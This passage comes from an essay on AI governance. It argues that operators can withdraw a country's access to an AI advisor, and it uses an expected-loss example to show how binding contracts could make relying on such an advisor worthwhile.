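All these motives are compatible with access that the operator can withdraw. A builder that sells cheap answers to win friends has more influence if it can threaten to stop. A builder worried about misuse has a legitimate reason to cut off a client who asks how to make a virus. A company that does not know what its advisor will cost to run in ten years will hesitate to promise a fixed amount of computing time.

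Promises of cooperation can change quickly. In 2024 the United States sponsored a resolution that included equitable access, and in 2026 it refused any international scheme to control AI. The two positions do not strictly conflict, but a country that had planned around American cooperation would have reason to worry. China could withdraw its help too, although people who complete its training courses will keep what they learn.

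The operator can also earn more by giving up some of its power to withdraw access. Suppose a country could save $50 million a year by replacing some of its medical specialists with the advisor, but would have to spend $300 million rebuilding its hospitals' expertise if the operator cut it off. If the chance of that is 20 per cent each year, the expected annual loss is $60 million, so the country should keep its specialists. If a binding contract reduced the chance to 5 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $15 million, and the country could pay up to $35 million a year for the service.

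This is the best reason to expect some binding promises, and it does not depend on anyone accepting common heritage. But it applies mainly to countries that can pay, and a contract with a company does not bind the company's government. If the US government ordered the operator to stop serving a country, the operator would probably obey. It might have to pay damages, but the country's hospitals would still need the specialists they no longer had.
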